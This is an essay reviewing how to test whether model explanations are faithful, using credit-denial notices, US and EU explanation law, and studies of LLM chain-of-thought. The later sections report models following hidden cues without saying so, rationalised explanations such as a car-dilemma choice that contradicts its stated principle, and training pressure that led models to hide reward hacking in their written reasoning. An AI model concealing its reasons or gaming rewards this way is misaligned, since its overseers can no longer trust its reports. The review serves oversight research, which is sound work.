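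Only one of three tests, a removal curve that tracked the model's accuracy, did so. Another added noise to the top features and measured the change in output, but its scores rose and fell. The third rated explanations by their similarity to those from other methods, and its scores barely changed until half the records had the wrong explanation. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this third test also has a basic flaw, which is that a bad explanation will probably score highest if most of the explanations in the pool are bad.

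*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a general measure of this kind of quality, called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a test prefers u to v, given that u really is the more faithful explanation:

D(F) = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v ).

A test with a diagnosticity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss at picking the more faithful explanation. Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs where everyone agrees which explanation is more faithful, and these are hard to find. Pairs that include a shuffled explanation will do, but pairs of serious explanations that are close in faithfulness usually won't, and those are the pairs an auditor needs help with.

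Removing the least important pixels first can favour the edge detector, even though the edge detector ignores the model. This test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks low really make little difference, and the edge detector may have been right about them by luck. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that filling a flat patch of colour with the average colour removes little information, so the test is biased towards any map that ranks flat patches low.

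Both views therefore seem right, but about different tests. An auditor should first run the candidate tests on the model being audited, using deliberately damaged explanations, and discard any test that can't detect the damage. The tests need to be checked on that model because, as Sun notes, conclusions about faithfulness vary between tasks and models. If the remaining tests still disagree, accuracy alone won't settle which one to use, and the auditor has to consider what the explanation is for. A provider could then argue for whichever test gives it the best result, so the auditor should settle on the test and the reasons for it before seeing any results.

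### What a US denial notice has to describe

Credit denials are a good place to try this because the law says a good deal about what the explanation is for. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Its official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, calls for reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so the rules come close to making faithfulness a legal duty.

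But the regulation does not set a method for choosing the principal reasons, and it requires little detail. According to the instructions for the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The official interpretation offers two example methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

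These two methods produce different notices for the refused applicant. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the postcode again ranks last, so a two-reason notice omits it. The other comparison is with applicants who only just passed, with exactly 3 points, and who therefore have either a missed payment alone or both of the other marks. If the three marks occur independently, at the rates given earlier, 36% of these applicants have the missed payment and 64% have the other two. The missed payment then scores 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, the postcode 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 and the card use 1 × 0.36 = 0.36, so the postcode ranks second and the notice has to name it.

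Shanklin and colleagues favour the comparison with applicants near the passing score. A denial notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the natural contrast is with people who were barely approved. That comparison also shows applicants where they fell short.

The law's history supports this too. When Congress introduced the notices in 1976, the Senate committee reasoned that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. Comparing with all applicants weakens that pressure whenever the suspicious factor is common, as the flagged postcode is here.

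### When two factors count only together

The same purposes also matter for a harder choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine it using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the largest of these shares. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

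Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (overdue debt) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the factors could be added. Whichever of the two interacting factors is added second gets the whole 4, so each averages 2. Delinquency and inquiries therefore have the largest Shapley values, and a notice that gives two reasons would list those.

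Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender denies anyone above 6, correcting the utilisation alone would bring the score down to 5.5 and get the applicant the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the score at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 7. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

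The standard tests don't settle the matter. The table compares three possible notices, with zero as the replacement for each factor:

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Average Shapley value | Most that one correction removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 2.75 | 3 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 | 2 | 4 |
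| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The Shapley notice scores best on sufficiency, and the notice that combines one interacting factor with delinquency scores best on comprehensiveness. None of these calculations contains an error, so better measurement would not remove the conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Suppose the 4 points applied when *either* the history or the utilisation was bad. An applicant with both problems would gain nothing by correcting only one, so this rule would score both factors at zero. The Shapley values would still be 2 each, so they don't show whether an applicant needs to correct one factor or both.

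Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but comprehensiveness seems the better fit if the notice exists to help people correct their records. It measures how far the score would fall if the applicant fixed everything on the list. In the first version it selects a notice with one of the interacting factors, and in the second it selects delinquency and inquiries, again the pair that would lower the score most. A lender with a different purpose, such as dividing responsibility for the score fairly among the factors, would have a reason to keep the Shapley ranking, but it would have to explain why that purpose should govern a notice to the applicant.

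### The US rules in late 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that writes Regulation B, once gave more explicit guidance. A 2022 circular confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB withdrew both in 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew at once, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

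The statute, the regulation and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons, and the CFPB's April 2026 rule left the notice requirement in place. The same rule ended the use of disparate impact under the Act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact means judging a lending practice by its statistical effect on different groups, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB set the change to take effect on 21 July 2026.

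An applicant who learns that their postcode counted can no longer use the Act to object just because it hurts one race more than another. They would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race, for instance by choosing the postcode as a stand-in for race. An accurate notice would help them start looking for that evidence, so leaving the postcode off the notice now does more harm than before.

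### EU rights to an explanation

EU law gives applicants two rights to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

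The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, and a plausible account of how such scoring usually works would not be enough. It also has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

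The Court's suggestion favours counterfactuals, which don't always identify the same reasons as a US notice. For the applicant with interacting factors, a counterfactual explanation would show that lower utilisation alone would have secured the loan, which the Shapley notice leaves out. For the applicant with the flagged postcode, it could show less, because changing the postcode alone would not reverse the denial. A list of the single changes that would reverse the denial would be true, but it would omit the postcode and so would hardly describe the principles the lender actually applied.

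Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if it was based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It can also cover decisions that a human made with the system's help, whereas the GDPR right to an account of the logic mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

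Article 86 doesn't use the word "accurate" or set a test of accuracy. A false explanation could hardly be meaningful, so the article implies some standard of truth, but the explanation has to be true of the decision as well as the model. If a loan officer sees a score of 6 and refuses the applicant for an unrelated reason, a perfect account of the score would misdescribe the decision. The duty to explain also falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that bought its model may have only black-box access, so its explanation can be little better than what the provider tells it or what its own tests show.

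The US rule is the most explicit of the three about accuracy, since it refers to the factors actually scored and forbids leaving out a principal one. The Court reads Article 15 as requiring a true account of the procedure as well as its result, which could require more than a short list of reasons. Article 86 leaves the most for courts to settle.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

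An explanation that passed every test could still be wrong about the facts, because the tests check only whether it describes the model accurately. The simplest case is bad data. If a credit bureau has recorded someone else's debt in an applicant's file, a faithful notice will cite that debt even though the applicant doesn't owe it.

Oh and Jin (2026) make a more general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Scientists often train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. This depends on two checks. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation matches the model. But neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so even perfect results on both would not show that the two work the same way. Oh and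 Jin accept that the explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test with other evidence.

Their argument is about science, but it also applies to credit. Suppose high utilisation predicts default mainly because people who lose their jobs both borrow more and fall behind on payments. A model could use utilisation, predict defaults well and have a completely faithful explanation. But an applicant who borrowed from a relative to pay down the card would get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

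Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough to justify relying on a prediction, and a denial notice is meant only to describe what the lender scored. But a faithful explanation doesn't show that high utilisation causes default or that postcode is a fair measure of risk. A lender that makes either claim needs evidence about borrowers, which no faithfulness test provides.

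## Do language models report the reasons that moved their answers?

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads the whole application, makes the decision and writes a paragraph explaining it, called a self-explanation. A tester can add one thing to the application, see whether the decision changes, and then see whether the self-explanation mentions the addition. Testers need a method like this because the self-explanation contains no numbers to compare with the model's weights, and an application can run to thousands of words, which is too many to try every combination of its contents.

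### The hint test

In a hint test, the tester asks a question and records the answer, then asks again with a cue that points to a different answer but is not a good reason for it. If the model switches to the cued answer and its explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

Suppose a model approves a loan application. The tester then adds the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to the file, and the model denies the loan and gives high card use as the reason. The file showed the same card use when the model approved the loan, so card use alone can't explain the change. The tester should also repeat the original question several times, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and some would have changed without the added line.

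In the best-known test of this, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. In other prompts, the user suggested an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models' reasoning defended whatever answer they had picked and never mentioned the order of the options.

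In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole text with dots. If the answer stays the same after all these edits, it probably didn't depend on the text. But the text could still describe the model's reasons correctly, just as a form filled in after a decision can be accurate. These tests therefore measure whether the model needs its written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is true.

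Later tests covered reasoning models, which companies train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put an answer in the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned their hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The two studies got very different rates for DeepSeek-R1, so a disclosure rate applies to the cues tested and shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the model.

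### Closed models on medical questions

The test gives no information when the cue doesn't change the answer, and some newer models ignore the traditional cues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". In a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

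But other cues still strongly influence models' answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three closed models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by between 65 and 74 percentage points.

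ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of the wrong-hint cases. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions with text patterns, so they may have missed subtle ones, but a few misses wouldn't explain rates near zero. Although Claude mentioned the hint more often, it was no more resistant to wrong hints than ChatGPT. Its mentions would still help a doctor reading the explanation see where the answer came from.

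The same researchers repeated the position test, using worked examples whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the real question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position, but the position had almost no influence on the answers. A provider that ran only this test could truthfully report that it had found no concealed influence, even though the same models failed badly with a different cue.

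In a third experiment, each model quoted the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning, and the researchers blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues see this as a sign of rationalisation, but not proof. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could rely on all of them and still reach the same answer when one is removed. Retraining tests have the same problem when two features carry the same information.

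### Where the cue comes from

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also gets information from tools, such as an email search or a database query. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the cue comes from a tool instead. They used 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

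Each scenario was a request for help with a two-sided question, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and contained a cue that revealed which side the user preferred. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call result. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

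Gema and colleagues set a higher bar than a mention. They counted an influence as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose reasoning discloses this, then

undisclosed following = F × (1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning discloses it in 60% of those, then one answer in five (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follows the cue with no disclosure in the reasoning.

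All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less when they had to infer the preference than when they read a summary. The gap in V between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also followed the cue without disclosing it more often when it came from a tool result, by 3 to 21 points.

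Some of that gap may reflect chance rather than concealment. A model that picks a side for other reasons will sometimes match the user's preference by chance, and then there is no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't eliminate it. Answers followed the preference less often when it came as raw material from a tool (43%) than when the user summarised it (58%), so a larger share of the matches in the tool condition could be due to chance. This matters most for the OLMo models, which rarely followed cues from tools.

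The exact rates also depend on which judge is used to assess the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used one language model as the judge and checked its results with another. The second judge's results showed more disclosure in every model but the same main patterns.

The researchers then tried two simple remedies. First, they instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. For seven models, this narrowed the gap between how often they followed cues from tools without disclosing it and how often they did so with cues in the user's message. The gap widened for four others. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without disclosing it. The second remedy, telling the models that someone would review their reasoning, changed the gap by at most 7 points.

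Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then tried to detect which answers the models had tailored. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Also seeing the models' reasoning raised its score by no more than 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker model gained slightly more from the reasoning but performed worse overall.

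A lender's model would probably use a tool to fetch the applicant's credit file and address as raw records. All 15 models disclosed least when they received information this way. The rates may be different for a postcode than for a user's preference, but an auditor should still plant cues in the records the model retrieves as well as in the user's message.

### The self-consistency objection

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because the tests compare a model's outputs with each other without examining how the model produced them. A model could generate its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, or its designers could have trained it to appear consistent while hiding something. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call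 the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

Whether an outsider can check an explanation's faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. If a faithful explanation has to describe the model's internal process, someone with only black-box access can never confirm one. If it has to describe what the output depended on, the hint test provides direct evidence without access to the weights, because the answer changed when the tester added the cue.

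The objection is strongest against explanations that pass a hint test. A model that mentions the branch manager's opinion may still leave out the postcode, and the test would not detect the omission. But if consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank say, failing the test is still evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, even though passing is not evidence that it is faithful.

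Parcalabescu and Frank discuss two reasons to interpret even a failure with care. The first is that a model might not recognise the cue as an influence, in which case we shouldn't expect it to report one, although its explanation is still no more accurate. The second, more serious reason is that an added cue may shift the model's attention to something else in the input. If the manager's remark made the model pay more attention to the card use, then the card use was one of the reasons for the denial, and the explanation was incomplete rather than invented.

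Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which needs no planted cue. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then converts both sets of values to shares and compares them. In the lender's original formula, the missed payment, postcode and card use contribute 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of the score. If their shares in the explanation were 3/4, 0 and 1/4, the mismatch would show that the postcode was missing from the explanation.

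The measure inherits the problems of Shapley values, including their reliance on inputs with words missing. It also compares what the explanation drew on, not what the explanation says, so it could miss an explanation that drew on the postcode without naming it. Parcalabescu and Frank call the measure a small step and still describe it as a measure of consistency. Tests that use a model's internal activity are meant to go further.

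### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint tests and other evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- Each step has to matter to the conclusion.
- The conclusion has to depend on the reasoning.
- The reasoning has to include every critical cause.
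- The steps have to be sound.

Hint tests mostly expose failures of the third condition. Barez and colleagues also describe models that correct mistakes without saying so. For example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have found the correct value some other way.

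They worry that researchers rely on such reasoning anyway. They collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing how the model worked. Among medical papers, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

Zaman and Srivastava replied that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming a hint, so hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Every explanation leaves something out, and a model may report several real reasons but omit one. Barez and colleagues mention this reply only briefly and answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

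The two sides are closer than they sound. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to describe every computation, and they accept that an incomplete one can be informative. The dispute is about how serious an omission must be to make an explanation unfaithful. The hint test has an advantage here because a cue that reversed the answer was clearly critical to it. An explanation that omits the cue is therefore missing an important cause, even if everything it mentions is true.

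The explanation may still be useful, depending on the reader's purpose. A doctor may be able to check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model gives, even if the model reached it by another route. But someone checking whether a lender used the postcode gains nothing from an explanation that is accurate only about other factors. Every statement in the lender's original notice was also true. So for audits of sensitive features, Barez and colleagues have the better argument.

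Their opponents have a stronger argument about difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps help produce the answer. A model may also have to write down a harmful plan that has several stages, and a monitor only has to catch part of it. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring and that their faithfulness should be judged task by task. Deciding one loan application probably takes far fewer intermediate steps than making a long plan, so a lender has less reason to assume that its model's written reasoning produced the decision.

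### Can an observer predict the model?

Mayne and colleagues take a different approach that needs no misleading cue. If an explanation reveals the criteria that a model uses, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A₀ is the observer's accuracy when they know the model's original answer but haven't read the explanation, and A₁ is their accuracy after reading it. The result is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. A value of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads.

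The lender's original formula makes a convenient example. Six other possible applicants differ from the refused applicant in one or two of the three marks. The formula denies two of them and approves four. An observer who knows only about the refusal might guess that all six will be denied, and would be right about two. After reading the notice, which blames the missed payment and the card use, the observer predicts a denial only for people who have both. That is right for five of the six, so

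NSG = (5/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) = 3/4.

The notice removes three of the observer's four errors, which is a very good score. The observer still wrongly expects the lender to approve the neighbour with a missed payment, a flagged postcode and ordinary card use. An explanation can therefore score well on NSG while leaving out the postcode, because NSG is an average and the omission affects only one case in six.

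Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair came from real records that differed in at most two features, so the study avoided many of the unrealistic inputs that cause problems in removal tests. Five other language models acted as the observers.

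Explanations from all 18 models made the observers more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. Most of those errors were avoidable, though some were not because the models' answers vary at random. For Gemma 3 27B, a perfect observer could have reached an NSG of 91%, but the actual NSG was 34.9%.

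A convincing explanation from any source might help an observer predict a model's answers, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. The advantage seems real but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so a model with no access to the original's workings provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain may arise because language models use similar criteria, which a plausible account will often describe correctly.

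### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers who read it make the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for most of the larger ones.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Its stated principle required continuing straight in both cases, but it saved the women both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

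A reader would have had no reason to suspect the first explanation, but changing a single input exposed the problem. Moral dilemmas also had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for a set of diabetes cases.

Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it stayed the same. On the income questions, changing the person's education raised the rate by at least 40% and changing their occupation raised it by about a quarter. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. In a dataset on the return of breast cancer, the worst-explained feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. These wider results don't support the conclusion that models mostly hide their use of sensitive features. The researchers think most of the failures reflect the difficulty of putting complicated criteria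 into words, rather than an attempt to hide bias.

That is reassuring up to a point. A neutral result for sex might mean that the explanations were honest, or that sex barely affected the answers. The models also had no obvious incentive to conceal anything in these tests. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average measure may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. An auditor concerned about a particular feature should change that feature directly, as the researchers did with the car, and use NSG to judge the explanations overall.

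### When training acts on the written reasoning

Companies could try to improve explanations by rewarding good ones during training. The danger is that the reward depends on how the explanation reads. In October 2026, Google published evidence from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model engaged in reward hacking and whether it mentioned doing so. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

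Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how the model's use of shortcuts changed during training. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

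Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But when Google did a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2025). When the training reward depended on a monitor that read the models' reasoning, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

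The same thing could happen with the lender's model. If reviewers mark down every explanation that mentions a postcode, the model can avoid the penalty either by not using the postcode or by using it without mentioning it. Leaving it out of the explanation requires no change to the model's decisions, so that may well be easier to learn. Reviewers would then like the explanations better but learn less from them. Training image classifiers to give more plausible explanations led to a milder version of this problem.

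Mayne and colleagues suggest instead that training should reward an explanation only if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in other cases. This ties the reward to what the model does, which is a clear improvement on rewarding text that reviewers like. But it would work only for features that vary across the training cases. If every case has the same postcode, leaving the postcode out of the explanation would not reduce the reward.

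An auditor who plans to rely on a model's written reasoning should ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the wording of that reasoning. If it did, a lack of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

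## Can looking inside a model show whether its explanation is true?

Parcalabescu and Frank objected that hint tests compare a model's outputs with each other and never examine how the model produced them. An auditor who has the weights of the lender's language model can examine that process. As the model reads an application, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word and passes them to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine the answer. If the self-explanation gives the missed payment as the reason for a denial, the auditor can check whether activations related to the missed payment led to the denial.

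### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict one fact from a model's activations. The auditor could run thousands of applications through the lender's model, record the activations just before each decision, and train a probe to tell flagged postcodes from the rest. If the probe does no better than guessing, that somewhat supports an explanation that omits the postcode, though the probe might be too simple or the auditor might have picked the wrong layer. If the probe succeeds, the omission looks more suspicious. But the model has read the whole application, so its activations may encode the postcode even if the postcode doesn't affect the decision.

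Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether something *changed* the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. They labelled a case as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and dropped any case where the reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes could partly predict which answers the hint would change, scoring between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing.

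When a model gives the hinted answer, a reader can't easily tell whether it would have given that answer without the hint. The early probes did about as well on this question as GPT-5-nano, a language model that read the full reasoning. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. In the same study, another probe identified which option the hint had named with over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy stayed high even when the model's answer didn't follow the hint.

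Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their main probes relied on. A probe might, for example, detect that the model is unsure of the answer, since a hint can sway an unsure model more easily. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a similar hint experiment in which probes using activations from the question alone scored about 0.65. Probes that seem to detect rationalisation may therefore be partly detecting hard questions.

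### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether some of a model's activations affect its answer. The auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, then repeats one run while replacing those activations with the ones from the other run.

Suppose the language model gives a denial a probability of 0.9 for the neighbour with a missed payment, a flagged postcode and ordinary card use, but only 0.2 when the postcode is unflagged. The auditor reruns the unflagged version with activations copied from the flagged one at a single layer, and the probability rises to 0.7. The copied activations have restored (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 71% of the difference. If the self-explanation mentioned only the missed payment, this result counts against the explanation, because both versions of the application had the missed payment. To test the missed payment,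 the auditor would compare runs with and without it. A large effect would support the explanation, but wouldn't show that it was complete.

A successful patch shows that some activity is enough to push the answer, but not that the original run needed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tested both in a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic word problems. The researchers copied activity from runs where the model reasoned in writing into runs where it answered directly. Copying from one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between words) had no meaningful effect. Copying from many heads together moved the output towards what the model produced after reasoning, while random activity in the same places did not. When the researchers switched the heads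 off, the model got more answers wrong.

Activity copied from a *different* problem also helped, though less. Some of what the researchers copied was therefore not specific to the problem. It may reflect reasoning in general more than the content of any written step, so a patch can work even if the written steps are not true.

Patching can also produce a faithfulness score. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, patched every word and layer in turn and recorded how much each one affected the answer and how much it affected the explanation. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of effects, which is 1 when they are in proportion. Suppose the three marks on the lender's application affect the answer by 3, 2 and 1, and affect the explanation by 3, 0 and 1. The similarity is

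(3×3 + 2×0 + 1×1) / (√14 × √10) = 0.85.

Like CC-SHAP, this measure compares what the explanation drew on instead of what it says, so an explanation saying that the postcode had no influence would still get a high score.

The two measures can disagree badly. On 100 commonsense questions, CC-SHAP gave the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 a score of 0.89 and the 27-billion version 0.15. Their patching scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Yeo and colleagues argue that patching is more reliable because it avoids the unrealistic inputs that Shapley values need, but a reader couldn't tell from these scores alone whether the larger model's explanations were much worse or about the same.

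### Removing a concept

Researchers can often find a pattern in a model's activations, called a direction, that represents a concept and grows stronger when the concept is present. They can then add or subtract that pattern and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a notice blames a denial on missed payments. If subtracting the pattern for missed payments makes a denial much less likely, and subtracting the one for postcodes makes no difference, that supports the notice, while the opposite result would count against it.

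Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. They had five open models answer each question directly and again after reasoning, and identified the concepts that were active at the moment of answering both times. They then removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured

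Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared concepts).

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average drop from about 50% to 54%. So an auditor who found that the reasoning and the answer activated much the same concepts would learn little about whether those concepts produced the answer.

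A high Δp doesn't show that the text is complete either. If the postcode is active in both runs, it counts as a shared concept and can raise the score, even if the reasoning never mentions it. In Wang and colleagues' case studies, the reasoning left out some concepts that had a large effect. The score also varies by layer, and neighbouring layers of Llama can differ by as much as 0.3. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest layer or the average, so a provider can choose the more flattering one.

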